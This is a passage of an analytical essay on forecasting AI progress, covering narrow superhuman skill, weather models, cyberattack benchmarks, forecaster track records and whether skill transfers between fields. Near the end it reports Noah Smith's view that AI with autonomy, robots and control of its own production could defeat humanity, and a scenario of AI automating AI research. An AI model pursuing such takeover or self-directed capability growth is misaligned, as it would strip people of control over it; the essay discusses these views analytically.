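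The kind of field seems to matter even when the same people make the forecasts. The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked one group of researchers about many kinds of task, and Levermore found that text generation and coding then progressed faster than they had expected, and robotics more slowly. For example, their median forecast for folding laundry as well as the best humans was 5.5 years, but it still hadn't happened after six and a half. Enthusiasm is another possible explanation for why the forecasts for driving and radiology were too early, since Brin and Musk were promoting their own companies' cars and Hinton was a champion of deep learning.

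### The argument for early arrival

The case for expecting superhuman skill in some fields long before general AI has three premises.

1. To be superhuman in a field, an AI needs only the skills of that field.
2. Where a computer can check the answers, developers can turn computing power into skill.
3. Computing power and investment keep growing.

If these claims are true, developers should eventually be able to pass the best humans in one checkable field after another, even if their systems are bad at everything else. But the argument gives no dates, and it doesn't imply that forecasts will be too late. Someone who accepts all of it could still predict superhuman skill too early.

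AlphaGo and AlphaFold are good evidence that AI needs only a field's own skills to succeed in it, since neither system could do anything else. This premise is less useful for whole jobs, because the skills a job needs may include a good deal of general ability. A driver has to recognise a closed work zone and guess what a police officer wants, and a radiologist has to talk to other doctors. AI also can't do a whole job until it can do every task in it. If a job has ten independent tasks, the last takes AI almost three times as long to master, on average, as a typical one, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of ten fields.

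The link between checkable answers and skill is clearest in AlphaGo Zero, which got a definite result from each of its millions of practice games. Driving also produces definite results, but more slowly. At its present mileage and crash rate, Waymo has roughly 34 injury crashes to learn from every three months. It can also learn from near misses and simulations, but engineers have to build the simulations and may leave out situations they haven't thought of.

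Easily checked answers aren't always enough for AI to succeed early in a field. AlphaFold also needed half a century of laboratory measurements, which no amount of computing could have replaced in 2020. The video game Angry Birds has a score and runs on a computer, and players can lose without consequence. In 2016 researchers thought AI would probably beat the best players within four years, but by early 2023 it still hadn't, according to Levermore's scoring. The most likely reason is that no large company thought the game was worth much effort. If so, developers can buy skill in fields with checkable answers, but they also need a reason to spend the money.

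Companies invested heavily in self-driving cars for years before they had even a small service, so investment alone is not a reliable predictor of progress. AlphaFold 2 improved on the first AlphaFold mostly through a better design. Growth in computing power matters most where developers already know how to use it, and that growth may not last. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, but consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow progress before 2030.

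### Persuasion without a cheap check

Persuasion is an exception to the pattern. A computer can't tell whether an argument has changed someone's mind, so researchers have to ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues needed thousands of people to measure the effect properly. Anyone who ranked fields by the five conditions in 2023 would probably have put persuasion well behind mathematics, yet AI out-argued champion debaters several months before it solved a Millennium problem.

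The persuasion result doesn't contradict the argument for early arrival, which is only that AI will do well where answers can be checked. But the argument leaves out another way for AI to become superhuman. The models that beat the debaters were ordinary general models, so persuasion benefited from money that companies had spent mainly for other reasons. Their lead also depended on writing long replies very quickly.

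A general model may overtake specialists in a field whose results can't be checked if the field mainly rewards knowing many facts and writing quickly. This advantage is greatest in short contests. It helps less with changing someone's mind permanently, where AI's measured lead over humans was small.

### Weather forecasting

Anyone who fills in such a table in 2026 already knows which fields came early, and could easily decide in hindsight that those fields had plenty of data. Weather forecasting is a useful check because two researchers wrote down their view of its data before the outcome was known.

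Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid and use the laws of physics to calculate how each part will change. The best-known one belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A machine-learned model instead learns from decades of past weather which conditions tend to follow which. Anyone can check its forecasts by waiting a few days, or immediately by testing it on past weather left out of its training.

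Rasp and Thuerey (2020), in *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations*, built the best data-driven weather model of its time on a standard test. They trained each version for about a day on a single graphics card. The error in its three-day forecasts of a common measure of large-scale pressure patterns was still 74% larger than ECMWF's. Larger networks did better, but the gains were flattening and the networks increasingly memorised the past instead of learning general patterns. Rasp and Thuerey concluded that machine learning alone was unlikely to close the gap, because too little training data existed.

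Pessimism about AI weather forecasting was not unusual in 2021. *Advances and prospects of deep learning for medium-range extreme weather forecasting* (Olivetti and Messori, 2024) quotes a popular review from that year, which said deep learning needed "a number of fundamental breakthroughs" before it could compete with physics-based forecasts. From early 2022, at least seven research groups reported more accurate forecasts of key variables than ECMWF's main physics-based forecast. *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (AI World, 2026) reports that in 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading operational system on 90% of 1,380 targets and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. In February 2025 ECMWF began running its own AI system alongside the physics-based one, and reported gains of up to 20% while using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast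 (ECMWF, 2025).

Someone applying the five conditions in August 2020 would have marked weather "no" for both data and heavy investment. Rasp and Thuerey, who had just tried forecasting weather with AI, doubted that there was enough data to compete with models on ECMWF's grid of about 10 kilometres. Both marks soon changed. Enough data already existed for DeepMind's GenCast to outperform ECMWF's leading set of probabilistic forecasts in 2023, using a grid of one degree, or about 110 kilometres at the equator (Chantry 2026). Olivetti and Messori give large technology companies a crucial role because they brought computing power and machine-learning experts that weather researchers had lacked.

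Early success in weather has also been uneven. Developers usually train these models to minimise the average squared error, which rewards cautious forecasts. If a storm is equally likely to bring 100 millimetres of rain or none, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 50 millimetres, even though that amount won't fall. Rasp and Thuerey's five-day rain forecasts contained no extreme events. ECMWF says its AI system predicts tropical cyclone tracks better than physics-based models do, but AI models still did worse on typhoons that suddenly change direction, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

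### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Attackers and security testers need to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it. An exploit is easy to check by running it on a test machine. A working exploit also proves that the flaw is real, but it is usually hard to prove that a program has no flaws left, so the search for flaws is only partly checkable. Both skills otherwise meet the conditions fairly well, so they should have improved quickly, with exploiting flaws perhaps ahead of finding them.

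AI models improved quickly at cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that two years before Claude Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. In controlled tests, Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks that would take professionals days.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploiting vulnerabilities, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April.

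Epoch AI found the evidence on finding flaws much less clear. In May, just after 21 large organisations got access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws they recorded was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily tested piece of software that people had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

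This is roughly what the conditions would suggest, although the comparison is weak because nobody has a good benchmark for finding flaws. Forecasters underestimated progress here too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for Cybench, a set of professional security competition tasks, was 62%. The actual score was 82%, the largest miss among the survey's five benchmarks. Some forecasters had assumed the tasks were very hard, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

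The conditions therefore worked fairly well for software flaws but would have misled a careful forecaster about AI weather prediction. They are most useful for identifying fields where AI will probably progress slowly, since anyone could have seen in 2012 that car crashes are dangerous. It's much harder to know whether a field has enough data until someone with a large budget tries.

### Which forecasters did best?

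Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were the main group who were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

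Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had already reached $100 billion by July.

Superforecasters are usually accurate because they start from how often similar things have happened before. This habit probably made them too cautious about AI, because progress was speeding up. They may be adjusting, since in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks was two years earlier than the experts'.

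The company leaders have a much worse record in AI Forecast Ledger, which grades the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only the IMO gold medal had come true. Three of the four misses were by heads of AI companies. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code. A prediction that comes true a year late still counts as a miss, so at least some of these three could still fit Todd's rule. The rule doesn't account for Musk's prediction, which would have needed to come true within months of its deadline, or for the earlier promises about robotaxis.

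### How good was the 2016 survey?

In 2023, Levermore graded the 2016 survey's 32 narrow milestones and judged that about as many had been met as expected. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The researchers surveyed scored 0.21, where lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. They would have scored worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times closer or further away, so they showed no general bias towards fast or slow progress.

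However, a score of 0.21 isn't impressive. Someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22 without knowing anything about the individual tasks. Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down made the researchers' forecasts look slightly worse than they were, but the researchers evidently predicted how many milestones would be met better than they predicted which ones.

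In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded the same survey and found that six milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and six arrived later. He was impressed until he looked at the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the 2022 respondents predicted, and none arrived later.

That comparison is biased toward early arrivals, because no milestone could yet be late when Alexander wrote in 2023. All the median dates from the 2022 survey were in 2024 or later. A better test uses the dates by which respondents gave each milestone a 10% chance of arriving. If they were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived before those dates, but eight already had. ChatGPT accounts for five of the new achievements, so they were partly a single surprise. But respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten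 years, and ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey.

### Why the dates were wrong

Some forecasters had a poor idea of what AI could already do. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion. Yet in 2022 researchers' median forecast for when AI would play well enough to win the World Series was 2027. AI researchers mostly specialise, so someone who works on robot arms may not follow poker programs.

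Alexander suggests that many people choose a number of years that sounds right instead of working out a date. For a problem that seems hard but not hopeless, they might say six years, whether they are asked in 2016 or 2022. If everyone did this, the predicted dates for a set of milestones would move six years later between the two surveys, and if people kept to their original dates, they wouldn't move. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two.

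Even people who follow AI closely, such as Todd, tend to expect at least a partial return to older, slower trends. Suppose an AI's time horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. After 20 months at the new rate, it will be 32 times as long. A forecaster who averages the two doubling times to get 5.5 months will expect it to be only about 12 times as long. Such caution was reasonable in early 2025, when the real speed-up was only about a year old, but the faster trend continued and the forecasts were too low. Many people also thought in raw percentages and so misjudged how scores would rise.

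Others reasoned from current failures. Rasp and Thuerey's weather model ran short of data, and they concluded that better-funded models would too. Sceptics of GPT-3 likewise expected its weakness at reasoning to persist in larger models. These failures were real, but they occurred in systems with specific designs and budgets. They support a forecast only if there is some reason to think that more money and several years of work won't fix them.

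Unclear wording also causes errors. In the 2016 survey, a task was feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe that, so Levermore counted only what laboratories had publicly achieved. Under the survey's definition, Angry Birds may have been feasible for years. Levermore and Alexander also disagreed about whether AI could write a good high-school essay by early 2023. Researchers who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-40 song gave a median of ten years, but others who were asked for the chance of it happening within ten years gave a median of 27.5%.

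Ambiguity shouldn't by itself make forecast dates too late, since a loose test can make the arrival date earlier and a strict one can make it later. It mostly makes forecasters hard to compare and keeps them from learning from their mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of AGI forecasting, and adds that experts using the same definition and data still disagree widely.

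AI systems may learn to forecast better partly because they can practise more. Developers can give an AI only the information available before a past event, ask for a prediction, then change its instructions and try again. People can't practise this way on events they remember, because they already know the outcome. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports.

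### Are the famous surprises a biased sample?

People remember the results on Go, proteins and the Navier–Stokes equations because they were surprising. Few remember a forecast that was about right, such as the 2016 prediction that AI would win at poker in 2019. A list of famous breakthroughs will make it look as if forecasters expected progress too late, just as AI Forecast Ledger's list of well-publicized predictions makes them look too optimistic. Finding out which impression is closer to the truth requires sets of questions chosen before the answers were known.

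*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed one such set. Of 111 questions about AI, 69 had clear answers by June 2023, and across these, forecasters showed no overall tendency to guess too high or too low. They underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Some of these questions had little to do with AI's abilities. For example, one measure covered the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

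The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's review were also fairly accurate. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the score was 40.7%. They underestimated progress on Cybench and on a test of ordinary computer use, but overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, where they expected 88% and the best model got 80.9%. However, half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they weren't typical forecasters, and they were predicting only about a year ahead.

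Timing creates another bias, because a late arrival becomes clear only after the deadline. When Todd wrote in October 2026, AI had already passed levels that people had predicted for December, but he couldn't yet see where it would fall short. His own forecast for AI revenue, for example, may turn out to be too high. This bias weakens his ranking somewhat, but it can't explain the large misses on questions that had already closed, such as the benchmark scores at the end of 2025.

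The objection is right about forecasts of AI in general, which showed no consistent bias up to about 2022. It is much less convincing for recent forecasts about mathematics, coding and similar work on a computer, because forecasters underestimated the speed of progress there even on questions fixed in advance.

Forecasts of economic effects have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by late 2026, and there hasn't been one. Revenue is the big exception. Epoch AI's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of the US economy, so AI companies can grow several times faster than predicted before the difference is easy to see in GDP.

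## Does superhuman skill in one field spread to others?

AlphaGo's skill at Go couldn't spread, because the system could only play Go. Most of the superhuman results of 2025 and 2026 came from general models, and a model that proves theorems can usually also write software and argue about politics. Specialised systems still exist, such as Waymo's cars and ECMWF's weather model. But in 2026, people more often call an AI "narrow" because its skills are uneven than because it was built for one task.

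A general model that becomes superhuman at mathematics might therefore get better at law or medicine too. AI may be superhuman in some fields and poor in others for only a few years if skill spreads easily, but this unevenness could last for decades if every field needs separate work, as in the earlier example of ten independent fields.

### Hanson's case for many separate abilities

The economist Robin Hanson argued in November 2026 that gains in mathematics and coding may not carry over to most jobs. This is part of his long disagreement with Yudkowsky over whether intelligence is mostly a few general ways of learning or a very large number of separate skills.

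People who learn mathematics easily tend to learn other hard subjects easily too, which seems to support the few general ways. Hanson bets that these people mostly have better brain hardware, which runs the same big library of human skills faster and more reliably. He points out that a country wouldn't get rich by training everyone mainly in mathematics, because there is little demand for it and practising it doesn't make people much more productive at other work. He expects AI to be more like that country than like the gifted student. Even if AI rapidly improved itself at mathematics and coding, he thinks it wouldn't learn other tasks much faster, so AI would take decades to spread through most of the economy.

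Hanson's economic evidence is weaker. He says AI companies' revenue has levelled off, and that programmers' total pay hasn't risen as it should if AI made them much more productive. But the leading companies' revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and July 2026, so any levelling off is recent. And employers who set pay and staffing once a year have hardly had time to react to coding agents.

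### How the gaps might close anyway

Some abilities, such as planning, checking one's own work and recovering from mistakes, are useful in nearly every field. If a model is good at mathematics mostly because of these abilities, much of its skill should transfer to accounting.

The gaps could also close without any skill carrying over, if AI takes over AI research. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) describes a scenario in which AI does most of the work of building better AI, progress speeds up, and the resulting systems are far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Williams has doubts about this and expects the systems to be more uneven, as sceptics argue. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments are about the speed and scale of progress, not its direction.

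On this view, AI has to become superhuman in only one more field, AI research. In a July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of that field. A few months later, his group forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027. He accepts that AI needs a great deal of data to learn and considers this the most plausible remaining barrier, but he thinks it matters less in AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data. That may be true, but many of the fields that come afterwards are short of data. For those fields, automated researchers would have to invent more efficient ways of learning or collect the data.

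A made-up example shows how much automated research could speed up progress in the world Hanson describes. Suppose 1,000 fields each need five years of one researcher's work, plus two years of real-world measurements that can start immediately but can't be sped up. With 500 human researchers, the research takes ten years. If AI does the work of 50,000 researchers, the research takes about five weeks, but the measurements still take two years. The last field is finished eight years sooner, even though no skill has spread from one field to another. The gain would be much smaller if the measurements took ten years, as they might in drug development.

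### Models that do well on one test do well on others

A model's score in mathematics is a good guide to its other scores, which would not be true if AI's abilities were really separate. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two tests put the models in exactly the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and hardly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks of different types.

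Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of hidden quantities that would explain such correlations. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) also found one dominant factor in a set of twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve imitate paid work, but these did not form a factor of their own, so there is no sign here that office work draws on a different ability from exam questions. Several factors did predict a model's score on a left-out benchmark slightly better than one factor could, although this depended on the statistical method.

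*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in similar studies of people, the main factor usually explains 40% to 60% of the variation. By this measure, AI models' abilities are more strongly correlated than people's.

Models' scores on different benchmarks correlate in large part because researchers test old and new models together. If you gave the same tests to children aged five to fifteen, their scores in reading, arithmetic and running would correlate strongly, because older children are better at all three. Zhu found that release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for release date cut the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to just under 60%.

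Krakauer thinks the general factor has started to break up. On four benchmarks, its share of the variation in scores fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason arrived. But the 64% comes from only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would typically give around 60%, so the drop is very weak evidence. Krakauer also warns that the samples are too small for firm conclusions.

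### Why a strong general factor doesn't rule out jagged ability

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, and that "it's not always obvious which is which". He contrasted this with people, whose abilities mostly improve together from birth to adulthood.

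Karpathy's remark seems to contradict the benchmark correlations, but an invented set of scores shows how both can be right.

| | Mathematics | Everyday puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 40% | 95% |
| Model A | 20% | 10% |
| Model B | 60% | 20% |
| Model C | 98% | 30% |

Both tests rank the models in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Yet model C is far above the adult at mathematics and far below at puzzles. The correlation does not measure this jaggedness because it compares the models only with one another, not with people. Benchmark scores can therefore rise together for years while the weakest skills remain below the human level.

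Some real failures look a lot like model C's. A few months after AI reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, the Sri Lankan engineer Anuradha Weeraman told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. In 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet released ARC-AGI 3, which consists of hundreds of game-like puzzles without instructions. Untrained people can solve all of them, but the leading AI systems of the time mastered none. Chollet concludes that AI has "a lot of different skills" but no general intelligence.

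It's hard to tell how quickly such gaps are closing. A company can train a model on questions similar to a famous trick question until it answers that one correctly, but the model may still fail at new kinds of question. ARC-AGI 3 is a better test because it measures how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. High scores on it would count against Chollet's view, unless developers had trained heavily on similar puzzles.

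### One ability, or a lot of separate work?

Even where scores rise together, skill may not be spreading from one field to another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a developer who improves it raises every score. In the "contingent" one, each skill needs its own training, and developers pay for all of it because customers want models that can do many things. The benchmark scores would look much the same either way.

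Epoch AI found a second, weaker pattern in the scores. Some models were better at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics than their overall level would suggest. Epoch AI called this pattern "Claudiness" because the five models that showed it most strongly were all Claude models. Anthropic's focus on agentic coding hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics, which slightly favours the contingent explanation. The weakness in mathematics didn't last, since Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. We can't tell from benchmark scores whether this was because coding skill eventually spread or because Anthropic put more work into mathematics.

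Experiments can separate the two explanations by training a model in one field and testing it in others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models and found that for most models that did well at mathematics, the gains hadn't carried over to other subjects. They then trained two versions of one 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics problems. One learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

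| Tests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as coding and science | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning, such as conversation | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both made the model much better at mathematics, but imitation ruined its performance on the simpler tasks. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changes a model's internal workings and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning does, so it probably overwrites skills the model already had. Reinforcement learning mostly rewards the model for using skills it already has.

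Two-thirds of the improvement that reinforcement learning produced in other reasoning came from a single planning test, so the gains are less broad than they look. The model's score on that test rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, and a jump that large may partly reflect the model learning to set out its answers properly. On a test of following instructions, it gained less than one point.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a much newer model, Kimi K2.7 Code. After reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks, the model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points. On a benchmark of software projects that take hours, it completed 5 of 20, up from 1 before training. The researchers compared its work before and after training and found that it had gained hardly any new knowledge and had mostly learned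 to see a job through to the end. This is the kind of shared ability that Hanson's opponents have in mind, although all six benchmarks test work on a computer.

Skill seems to spread less to work without checkable answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares rewards from an automatic check with rewards from a reward model, which is a second AI trained to predict which responses people prefer. Small models that practised on ordinary chat requests with a reward model became nearly as good at mathematics and code as models that practised on mathematics with checked answers. But when models practised only with checked answers, their progress on open-ended tasks levelled off, whatever they practised on.

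These results are evidence against both extreme views. Training in mathematics or code clearly improves some other skills, so the fields aren't as separate as Hanson's argument suggests. But the improvement is smaller outside reasoning, and smallest on tasks where nobody can check the answer, which make up a large part of most jobs. Companies' training runs are far larger than the ones in these studies and might spread skill more widely, but companies also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which they would hardly need if mathematics and code were enough.

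### Many services in place of one general AI

Skill doesn't have to spread if different systems cover different fields. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general AI could consist of many services that each do one kind of task. Software would send each request to the most suitable service. If none was suitable, the request would go to a service that trains systems for new tasks, and if that failed, to services that do broader AI research. By adding new services this way, the collection could eventually do whatever a general AI could. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services", and in a talk published by EA Global (2018) he explained that "comprehensive" has the same role in this name as "general" has in AGI.

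AI researchers in 2018 found it plausible that narrow systems could together do most paid work before a single broad system could. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey completed by 164 people at three AI conferences that year. Their median forecast was that narrow systems could together do 90% of the tasks people are paid for in 25 years, or by 2043, and that a single broad system would take seven and a half years longer. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years.

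Since then, single language models have learned to translate, code and answer medical questions. Drexler has acknowledged that he expected a separate system for each task. He still thinks his framework fits fairly well, because developers adapt general models to particular roles and combine them with other tools.

Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, argue that many narrow AIs could together act like one superintelligence. If so, a weakness in any one system is little reassurance, because another may make up for it. But at least one system has to have the missing skill. If every available system copes badly with unfamiliar situations, the group probably will too. General models differ mainly in overall ability, so adding a weaker one to a stronger one usually contributes little. Adding AlphaFold contributes much more, because it can do something the others can't.

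### Is superintelligence already here?

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Superintelligence is already here, today* that AI is already superintelligent. He wrote the essay when AI had only begun to solve Erdős's lesser-known problems, before the famous proofs of 2026. Computers have had superhuman speed and memory for decades, and he thinks they lacked only a reasonable grasp of language and concepts, which language models supplied. As a result, he says, an AI can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once, which no human can do.

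Smith grants that AI's abilities are jagged, but says that human abilities are too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and his rabbit is better at telling sounds apart, yet nobody concludes that humans aren't intelligent. Humans also came to dominate the planet without beating other animals at everything, so an AI might not need to beat us at everything to do the same.

This is a good argument against requiring AI to win at every task, but the usual definitions of superintelligence don't require that. Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains of interest, and Williams uses the word in nearly the same way. AI's exceptions are more serious than the minor ones humans have in working memory and hearing, and Smith lists several himself. He thinks AI could defeat humanity today if it also had permanent autonomy, long-term memory, highly capable robots and full control of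 its own production. An intelligence without any of these lacks much of what people expect from the word "superintelligence", so it seems better to keep the word for systems with that breadth and to call today's models superhuman in particular fields.

Smith also suggests that AI may never get far beyond people at judgement, taste or conversation, because the best humans may already be close to the limit of what is possible. In that case AI's abilities would stay uneven even if skill spread perfectly, because AI could not become superhuman in some fields. It could still match the best people in those fields and do the work faster and more cheaply.

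The choice of definition greatly affects forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments didn't delay it. Smith could agree with every technical detail of that scenario and still say the date was several years too late.
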